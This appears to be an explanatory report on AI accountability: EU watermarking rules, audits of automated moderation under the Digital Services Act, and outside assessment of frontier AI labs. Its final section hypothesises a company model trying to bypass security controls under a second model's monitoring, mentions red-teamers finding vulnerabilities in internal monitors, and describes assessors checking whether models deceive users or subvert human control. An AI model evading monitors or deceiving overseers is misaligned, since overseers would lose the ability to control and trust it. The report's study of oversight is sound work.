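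Text watermarks can also survive rewriting if enough text remains. In a second study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase watermarked passages. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. This is four times the code's minimum length, so a watermark might still be detectable in a rewritten essay but not in a rewritten email.

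The code requires providers to test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation, but doesn't set a maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own. Two companies could therefore both report success even if one's marks disappeared far more often.

Because metadata is easy to lose, two layers may protect a shared picture little better than one. Say that 90% of the copies of the hospital picture have lost their signed metadata, and the detector misses the watermark in 10% of copies. If these failures are independent, 9% of copies have no readable mark. If every copy with an unreadable watermark has also lost its metadata, the figure is 10%. In both cases, nearly all the protection comes from the watermark. Metadata is still useful in the copies that keep it, because it can identify which system made the picture and when,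 and a signature is stronger evidence than a watermark detector's statistical score.

### Whether platforms show labels

Most people will never run a detector, so they rely on social networks to read the marks and tell them. Two tests from October 2025 suggest that the networks often didn't. In one, *Indicator*, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only about 30% of them. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, so difficulty reading other companies' marks doesn't fully explain the failures.

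*The Washington Post* uploaded a video to eight platforms. The video was made with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people wouldn't look. Viewers can't tell whether a platform has deleted the credential or kept it without displaying anything.

Both tests took place before Article 50 applied, so platforms may have improved since. But the law's main duties fall on companies that generate or publish AI content, which may not include a network that just carries other people's posts. The code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. An image generator and an advertising agency could therefore both comply while the platform carrying their content removed the evidence that it was AI-generated.

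According to the code, the Commission tested designs for the EU icon in several member states. People noticed and understood the icon significantly better when it included a word such as "modified". The final icons therefore include "generated" or "modified", although deployers may use a basic version without either word.

### Who signed and how they comply

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section for deployers had 219, some of which also signed the section for providers.

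Anthropic marks text from supported models with a watermark and attaches Content Credentials to supported files. It supports 19 models, including several launched before August 2026, but the text watermark may be unreliable on six of the older ones under some settings. Anthropic marks output worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking to one region. Anyone can use its file checker. Its text detector is in private preview, open to groups the code protects, such as regulators, journalists and educational organisations, and to some businesses that need it for their own compliance.

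Google signed the code on 24 July. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says that Google uses both C2PA and SynthID and is working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI on SynthID tools that work across companies. OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio in August, according to Axios, although the code also covers longer text.

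### Objections to the system

Massin, who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, warns that overlapping AI labels and legal notices could confuse people. The hospital picture might carry the agency's icon, a notice from the platform and a small logo from the generator, all with slightly different wording. The Commission's icon tests don't settle this, because they compared icon designs and didn't measure the effect of a feed full of labels. But machine-readable marks don't add to this clutter, so the objection supports coordinating visible labels rather than marking less.

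Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people can't reach the detectors. Someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from a mark that only software can detect. For images, the code partly addresses this by requiring public detectors wherever the public may see the content. For free-form text, it lets providers restrict detector access to verified experts, because a weak result can mislead.

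That restriction has a good reason, as the case of the 180 wrongly accused students shows, but it can also leave the accused at a disadvantage. A school may qualify for access to Anthropic's text detector while a student doesn't, so the student can't check the result or test how the detector responds to other essays. A school that relies on a score should at least give the student the signed result and the false alarm rate.

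The hardest problem is content from models that don't mark anything. xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the signatories in November. They must still comply with Article 50 for systems they place on the EU market, but they can choose other methods, which authorities will have to assess one by one. People can also keep using older open models they downloaded before marking became common.

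Marking more content could make unmarked content more convincing. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. If viewers get used to labels on AI pictures, they may trust an unlabelled picture of a flooded hospital more than they would have before.

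## Automated moderation under the EU Digital Services Act

Social networks also use classifiers, AI models that sort content into categories, to decide which posts to remove or show to fewer people. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies all four kinds of check to these decisions. It requires a record of each decision, human involvement in complaints, published error rates for the automated tools and a yearly audit.

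The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission supervises them and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In August 2026 it added the platforms Roblox and Reddit to this group, along with ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

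### One removed post

Suppose a resident photographs real floodwater around a hospital and posts the picture. A classifier wrongly scores it as a deceptive AI image, and the platform removes it within a second, without anyone having looked at it.

Under Article 17, the platform must send the resident a statement of reasons. The statement must explain the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule the post broke, whether the decision was automated, and how to challenge it. Article 24(5) requires the platform to submit the statement to a public database run by the Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary compared with transparency reports and audits, partly because researchers can analyse something close to raw data.

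The database must exclude personal data, so nobody can connect an entry to a particular post or user. A researcher can see that a platform removed an image but can't view the image to judge whether the removal was right. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) found that the database's format supplies nothing for four sections of a fuller decision record, but does not describe this as a defect, because the database exists to provide transparency at scale.

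The resident can complain to the platform free of charge under Article 20. If the complaint shows that the picture broke no law or rule, the platform must restore it without undue delay. According to the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a complaint, or whether the reviewer may see the classifier's score first. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 may be less likely to believe the resident.

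If the complaint fails, the resident can go to an out-of-court dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

### Published error rates

Article 15 requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that the EU's standard template asks for three figures and the method used to calculate them:

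- Accuracy is the share of all the tool's decisions that were right.
- Precision is the share of its removals that were right.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught, so the miss rate is 1 minus recall.

The template calls for these figures "for automatically removed content". That content is enough to calculate precision, but recall also depends on the rule-breaking posts that the tool left up.

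Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. If a platform's three figures all come from the same set of test posts, they also reveal how many of those posts broke the rules:

share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

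The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No possible value |
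| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The accuracy of Facebook's automated moderation tools rounds to 100%, even though they miss nearly half of the posts that break the rules. Accuracy can mislead when problems are rare, as can an AI judge's raw agreement with experts. If 100 posts in a million break the rules, a tool that catches 52 of them and wrongly removes two others makes 50 mistakes, so it is 99.995% accurate.

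TikTok's figures imply that almost all of its test posts broke the rules. That can't be true of ordinary videos, so TikTok probably tested its tools on already-flagged content. If so, its 94% recall is weak evidence of how well the tools find harmful videos that haven't been flagged. Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all come from the same posts, because a tool with that precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate. They may be averages over different tools or countries.

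Taken literally, YouTube's recall means its tools miss 99.85% of rule-breaking content from users, yet YouTube reported a recall of almost 100% for ads. Given this contrast, Trujillo and colleagues question how to interpret and compare such figures. X would rank first by recall and YouTube last, but the order may depend more on how each platform chose its test posts than on how good its tools are.

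Precision matters most to the resident with the flood picture. YouTube's 86% precision means that about one in seven of its automated removals was wrong. Facebook reported taking 172 million actions on its own initiative in those six months. If its 96% precision applied to all of them, nearly seven million would have been wrong. The real number is unknown because the 96% covers only automated removals.

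An average can also hide poor results in a language with few removals. A tool with 98% precision in most languages and 60% in one that accounts for 5% of removals would still have about 96% precision overall. Article 42 therefore requires the largest platforms to report the indicators for each official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content.

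### Why reversed complaints don't measure errors

Platforms also publish the outcomes of complaints. For the second half of 2025, Pinterest was the only one of the eight to report partial reversals, which made up 0.5% of its outcomes. The share of decisions reversed is not a reliable error rate because it depends on who complains.

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 4,000 of the removals are wrong. One in ten of the people wrongly affected complains, as does one in fifty of the others, and staff decide every complaint correctly:

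| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 4,000 ÷ 100,000 | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 400 ÷ 100,000 | 0.4% |
| Reversals as a share of complaints | 400 ÷ 2,320 | 17% |

The platform could truthfully publish either of the last two figures, and neither is close to 4%. A platform that made it harder to complain would also lower its reversals as a share of removals, even though it would still remove as many posts by mistake.

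Readers therefore need to know how platforms compiled their statistics. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), which predates the standard template, found that many platforms did not explain this clearly.

### Comparing the database with the platforms' reports

Platforms report their moderation decisions both as individual statements in the database and as totals in their transparency reports, so outsiders can compare the two. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared them using all 353 million statements that eight social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days, and found that a significant fraction of the data was inconsistent.

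In July 2025 the Commission introduced the standard templates to make the reports easier to compare. Trujillo and colleagues then repeated the test with 630 million statements from the second half of that year. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, and the two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
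|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Some of the gaps may come from different definitions. Snapchat, for instance, attributed 1.8 million actions to users' legal notices in the database but only about 3,000 in its report, so it evidently classified the same kind of action differently in each. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap, because Snapchat submitted only 2.45 million statements in total.

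The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it usually acted on the day the content was posted. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. Nearly all of X's statements also described the content as synthetic media, a category TikTok never used.

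The Act requires platforms to submit entries to the database "without undue delay", but many arrived late. The median delay between a decision and its entry was 31 days at X, 18 days at TikTok and practically zero at LinkedIn.

The comparison can show that at least one of the two records is wrong or uses a different definition, but not which one. It also can't detect removals that a platform left out of both.

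### What the audit rules require

Article 37 requires each of the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance on each duty separately, using the audit risk model from accounting to decide how much work each one needs.

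The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would reasonably affect the conclusion. If the platform removed a million posts and sent a correct statement of reasons for 970,000 of them, its 3% error rate would pass under a 5% threshold but fail under a 1% threshold. The regulation leaves the number to the auditor, who must disclose it.

The platform may not interfere with the choice of sample. The sample must represent the whole audited period and take account of changes to the service, personalised algorithms and groups such as minors where relevant. The audit report must justify its size and method. For each duty, the auditor then reaches one of these results:

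| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on its benchmarks |
| Negative | The platform did not comply |
| No conclusion | The auditor could not reach reasonable assurance and must explain why |

A single negative result makes the overall opinion negative.

A weakness in these rules is that the auditor must base the audit criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to judge its own compliance, which the platform hands over before the audit starts. Suppose a platform sets a benchmark of answering 80% of complaints within a month, and meets it. An auditor who accepts that benchmark but finds it too lenient can give a positive result with a comment.

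The auditor must check published information for material errors, and the regulation suggests tests that independently reproduce accuracy figures. But it requires tests of the algorithms themselves only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers such tests necessary. An auditor could therefore accept a published precision of 96% without examining any removed posts.

The first audits often gave too little detail for readers to judge the samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) found that Snapchat's report stated a materiality threshold of 95% and an error margin of 5%. Reports by the accounting firm EY described checking samples for a "desired attribute" without specifying it. Deloitte did not explain when it used statistical sampling. A random sample of 59 statements with no defects is enough to give an auditor 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all statements are defective. Yet 5%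 of the statements Snapchat submitted in the second half of 2025 is more than 120,000.

### What the auditors found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round of audits. KPMG carries out such audits, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work well. KPMG found that 79% of the conclusions on individual duties were positive and 6% were negative, compared with 72% and 11% a year earlier.

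The overall opinions look much worse. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative one, largely because a single failure is enough. If each of 50 duties had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, 95% of services would fail overall. The results for individual duties are more useful:

| Duty | Negative in first round | Negative in second round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided | 15% | 43% |
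| Give users a statement of reasons | 26% | 5% |
| Tell people the outcome of their complaint | 15% | 24% |
| Publish transparency reports, including error rates | 31% | 22% |
| Submit statements to the database | 26% | 14% |

Platforms became better at producing statements and reports but worse at telling people what they had decided. The auditors found late answers to complaints, and statements of reasons that did not mention automation or how to challenge a decision. They also found duplicate and missing entries in the database, and reports that did not match the platforms' internal data. An outsider with only public data could not have found that mismatch.

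Snapchat received no negative conclusions in this round, but its database entries for the second half of 2025 were millions fewer than the number in its own report. The audit mostly covered an earlier period, so the gap doesn't prove that the auditor missed anything. It is an obvious thing for the next auditor to check.

### When auditors reach no conclusion

Auditors of Zalando, an online fashion shop, said they lacked the evidence to reach some conclusions. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram left some conclusions open mainly because the Commission was already investigating, and it gave no overall opinion. Auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence that they haven't seen. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) replies that Article 37 contains no exemption for duties under investigation. An auditor's job is to assess the available evidence,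 even though a regulator might always have more.

X's case shows how audits can be weakened when auditors reach no conclusion on duties under investigation. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) describes how X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on X's duties to assess and reduce risks to society, despite an open investigation. FTI reported that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

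According to KPMG, BDO's report contained no negative conclusions on individual duties but still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The regulation links a negative opinion to at least one negative conclusion, so even the overall opinion means different things to different auditors.

Platforms can legally change auditors, and regular rotation can protect independence. But a platform can also avoid criticism by replacing a critical auditor with one it expects to withhold judgement. Albert wrote in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed auditors' refusals to reach a conclusion.

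The third round is now appearing. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). An auditor can evidently reject a client's argument, but this did not make Pornhub change its policy.

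### What regulators did

By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the Act and opened 15 investigations. Three had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the fine was €120 million against X, over its advertising records and misleading verification badges. Scott and Jahangir note that the Commission has since fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

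The Commission has handled poor moderation data more gently. On 2 December 2026 it met platforms and national regulators to discuss data quality and the inconsistencies between the database and the reports. According to its account, *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation* (2026), participants committed to publishing the most accurate data possible, but the account mentions no deadlines. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that software should check every report against the template before publication. This would catch a missing language or a wrong country code, but not a false number in the right format.

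### Scale and unclear standards

Platforms can fairly point out that human review of every decision is unrealistic, since spending one minute on each of the 630 million statements would take 10.5 million hours. Auditors also recommend more automation for some tasks, such as notifying people who report content.

Platforms and auditors also complain that the standards are unclear. CCIA Europe (2023), a trade association for technology companies, asked the Commission to limit the first audits to duties that can be checked with a yes or no until regulators and courts had clarified the rest. The audit firm Forvis Mazars did not expect platforms and auditors to agree on what the criteria meant until the second round of audits. The complaint has some merit. An auditor can easily check whether a platform published a report, but "accurate" has no agreed meaning when each platform chooses its own test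 posts.

But unclear standards can't excuse every failure. The template clearly calls for figures by language, but three platforms gave them by country. It is also hard to blame a vague law for statements that never reached the database.

The Commission can reduce the uncertainty by supplying benchmarks. It published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their measures with them. Similar guidance could specify how to choose the posts used to measure precision and recall, so that figures from TikTok and Facebook would be comparable.

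### Whether the layers check one another

The checks on the flood picture rely on different people but mostly on the same evidence.

| Check | Main source of evidence | Could it show that the picture was real? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | Platform | No, but it tells the resident how to object |
| Database entry | Platform | No, because the picture isn't in it |
| Complaint | Resident and platform | Yes, if the reviewer considers the resident's evidence |
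| Published error rate | Posts that the platform selects and labels | Only if the picture is in the sample and a reviewer recognises the mistake |
| Audit | Mostly the platform's records | Only if the auditor examines removed posts |

The complaint is the only one of these checks that routinely brings in evidence from outside the platform, such as the original camera file or a news report about the flood in the photo. But the platform decides the complaint, and many people never make one. If its staff share the classifier's mistaken idea of what an AI image looks like, they will reject the complaint and record the removal as correct. The published error rate will then be too low, but it will match the platform's labels when an auditor compares them.

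The audit could be a more independent check if the auditor drew a random sample of automated removals and had separate reviewers judge them without seeing the platform's decisions. About 370 posts would be enough to estimate a precision of 96% to within two percentage points. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 31 hours.

Checking recall would take far more work. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 random posts to find 100 violations. A risk-based sample or planted test posts would take less work, but would mainly reveal the kinds of mistake the auditor already suspected.

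## Outside assessment of frontier AI companies

The EU makes the largest platforms pay for an annual audit. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, by contrast still largely choose which outsiders examine their safety work and how much those outsiders see. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

Suppose an AI company uses its newest model to write and run code on its own computers. A second model monitors this work and flags attempts to bypass security controls. The company says the monitor covers all the work and catches 95% of such attempts. Customers can't test either claim because the work takes place inside the company, so they have to rely on someone with access.

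### What AI assurance takes from accounting

In a financial audit, an independent examiner gathers evidence, checks the managers' claims against set criteria and signs a written opinion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to AI as the "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor determines whether a system complies with a law or another standard.

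Each criterion must let the auditor reach a clear answer from evidence available during the audit. "The monitor is adequate" would not qualify. A usable criterion might require that, in the past three months, the company ran the monitor on at least 200 planted attempts not used for tuning, and that the monitor caught at least 95% of them.

A criterion audit also needs public criteria, a narrow purpose, trained and accredited auditors, and results that are at least partly public. The auditor can either test the system directly or verify tests the company has already run. Lam and colleagues, who work at an audit firm and have used the method on hiring tools in New York, base their procedure on verification. Verification is more efficient when the company has its own audit team, and they argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to the tests to judge them impartially.

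However, direct testing can find problems that a company's own tests don't cover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Updates* that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where its tester worked with someone from Redwood Research. An auditor who only checked the paperwork for the companies' earlier tests would probably have missed these vulnerabilities.

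*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed procedure, a prototype with four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each group, a rubric that scores both the process and its results, and a report template. The researchers tried it on a private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. They found early signs that it was usable and could reveal problems specific to each system, but they call for larger and longer studies. Because they applied the prototype themselves, the trials don't show whether another assessor would reach the same conclusions.

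Kim, Kuehnert and their co-authors use "assurance" for constructive work throughout a system's life, and contrast it with audits, which they see as more punitive. But an assessor who helps design a monitor and later judges it is partly judging its own advice. For this reason, accounting rules limit the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

Accountants have entered this market too. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, has an offering with the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. It pairs a report on a company's controls with quarterly retesting. The report can show that staff followed the approval procedure for model updates, while a retest can reveal that an approved update made the product unsafe. If an update introduces a fault on a random day, the next quarterly test will be about six weeks away on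 average.

This kind of assurance requires a claim that someone can check, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that frontier companies make few standardised claims about safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. A criterion audit can therefore cover the monitor's 95% catch rate, but not a statement that the risk of losing control of the model is "very low". An assessor can explain an expert judgement on a statement like that, but can't give the sort of opinion that an accountant signs.

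### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI assurance levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which could gain work or influence if companies adopted its ideas.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
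|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of a model through an API, with limited internal information | Some model internals, sample training logs, records of computing use | Internals of all models, training data, any system or process | Full access, including to hardware and buildings |
| Automated monitoring | None specified | Limited, such as checks that the audited model is the one in use | Continuous tracking of models, deployments and computing use | Continuous tracking with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks |
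| Document review | What the company provides about the audited system | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents | Full safety cases and internal safety communications | All relevant records, checked against tamper-evident logs |
| Human judgement | Limited attack tests, interviews with key staff | Extensive attack tests, interviews across departments | Review of major decisions as the company makes them | Several independent teams, surprise inspections |
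| What it can't detect | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

At AAL-1, an assessor could test the company's model and read a description of the monitor, but would have to take the 95% figure on trust. At AAL-2, the assessor could repeat some of the company's tests and ask engineers how they respond to flags. If the monitor caught 190 of 200 planted attempts, its true catch rate on attempts of that kind would probably be between 91% and 97%. The assessor might still not learn that one research team runs the model on computers the monitor doesn't cover.

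An AAL-3 assessor could find that team, because it would have the authority to examine any part of the company and could compare the monitor's logs with records of all computing use. An AAL-4 assessor would consider that the company might have falsified those records, so it would also need evidence from the hardware itself, which the next section covers.

Brundage and colleagues give very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but not without it. They write that a very sceptical party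 would not rely on even an AAL-3 result when the stakes were very high.

The levels describe what auditors should be able to find, but nobody has measured how often they would find it. An organisation could start by planting known problems, such as a document that misstates the monitor's coverage, and counting how many an AAL-1 team and an AAL-2 team each found.

### Auditing the whole system

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. An AAL-1 audit covers a single system and reveals little about the company around it, while higher levels cover more of the company. A company may have dozens of models, including internal versions with fewer safeguards than the public product, and it may change a filter or connect a model to a new tool after the audit. It may also protect its public product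 well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) open to theft. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had approved.

The aviation industry learned this lesson long ago but still sometimes fails to apply it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the flight-control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been adequately trained to handle its errors. Aviation audits require independent auditors, a traceable process, and tests of the whole system for system-level faults.

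Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents to find out whether AI audits examine whole systems. They found 58 that examine how a system's parts work together, or how the system works with its users or with other systems. About two-thirds of these propose a method without applying an existing one. Technical performance is the most common subject, and some authors measure only a model but present the result as a finding about the system. For example, one audit of systems for diagnosing skin cancer reported only the models' accuracy measures, so it could not show whether doctors would use the results correctly.

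Few of the 58 audits examined the connections. Six assessed whether the parts were compatible, five whether a process had everything it needed, and four whether someone had clear authority over decisions. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", often without stating the person's position or qualifications. The researchers searched the databases in November 2024, so the review misses most of the recent work at frontier companies. Its results still suggest that an assessor auditing a whole AI company has few tested methods to borrow.

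Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) applies a similar argument to the timing of tests. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. According to Apollo, such testing could not have prevented the recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the danger then depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Apollo concludes that assessors need the same access as employees, though it is one of the organisations that would receive that access.

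### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun this work. Six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

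METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the part of the February report on the risk of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and it published both its original review and an updated one, with an explanation of the differences. Readers could therefore see what METR had objected to before the company responded.

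In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR read in the private version. The company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording accurately described the central estimate, so a check for false statements would have passed it, and only someone with the private figures could see how much it left out.

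METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether this affected important findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

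Redaction was a smaller problem in a broader exercise earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Deeper access may give an assessor better evidence but less freedom to publish it, though two reports on different subjects can't establish a trend.

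People who read a financial audit don't see the auditor's working papers either, but they can rely on the audit because the accounting rules are public and, for listed US companies, the PCAOB inspects the auditors. METR's readers have no equivalent safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

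### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's promise on 12 September with one of his own. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman promised "employee level" access and that the resulting pilot appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

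Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer engagement. The table compares these two pilots with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
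|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Approved staff, six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk from the company's models and practices | Whether models subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; discussions with researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
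| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; limits on using what employees say | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine versions of the model from different stages. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the model's internal workings during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, so its role is closer to consulting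 than assurance. All four can publish, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication or redact confidential information.

Transluce's most serious limit is that it can't publish results about internal-only models. It will have access to at least one such model. If it finds that this model deceives its users and the released models don't, its public report can describe only the released ones. Yet Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise from models a company uses internally. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but the public will have to trust that it does.

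Apollo's limit on using employees' remarks is easier to defend, because it protects OpenAI against an employee's honest mistake. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the remark, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But where no logs exist, OpenAI can keep a true and important fact out of the report.

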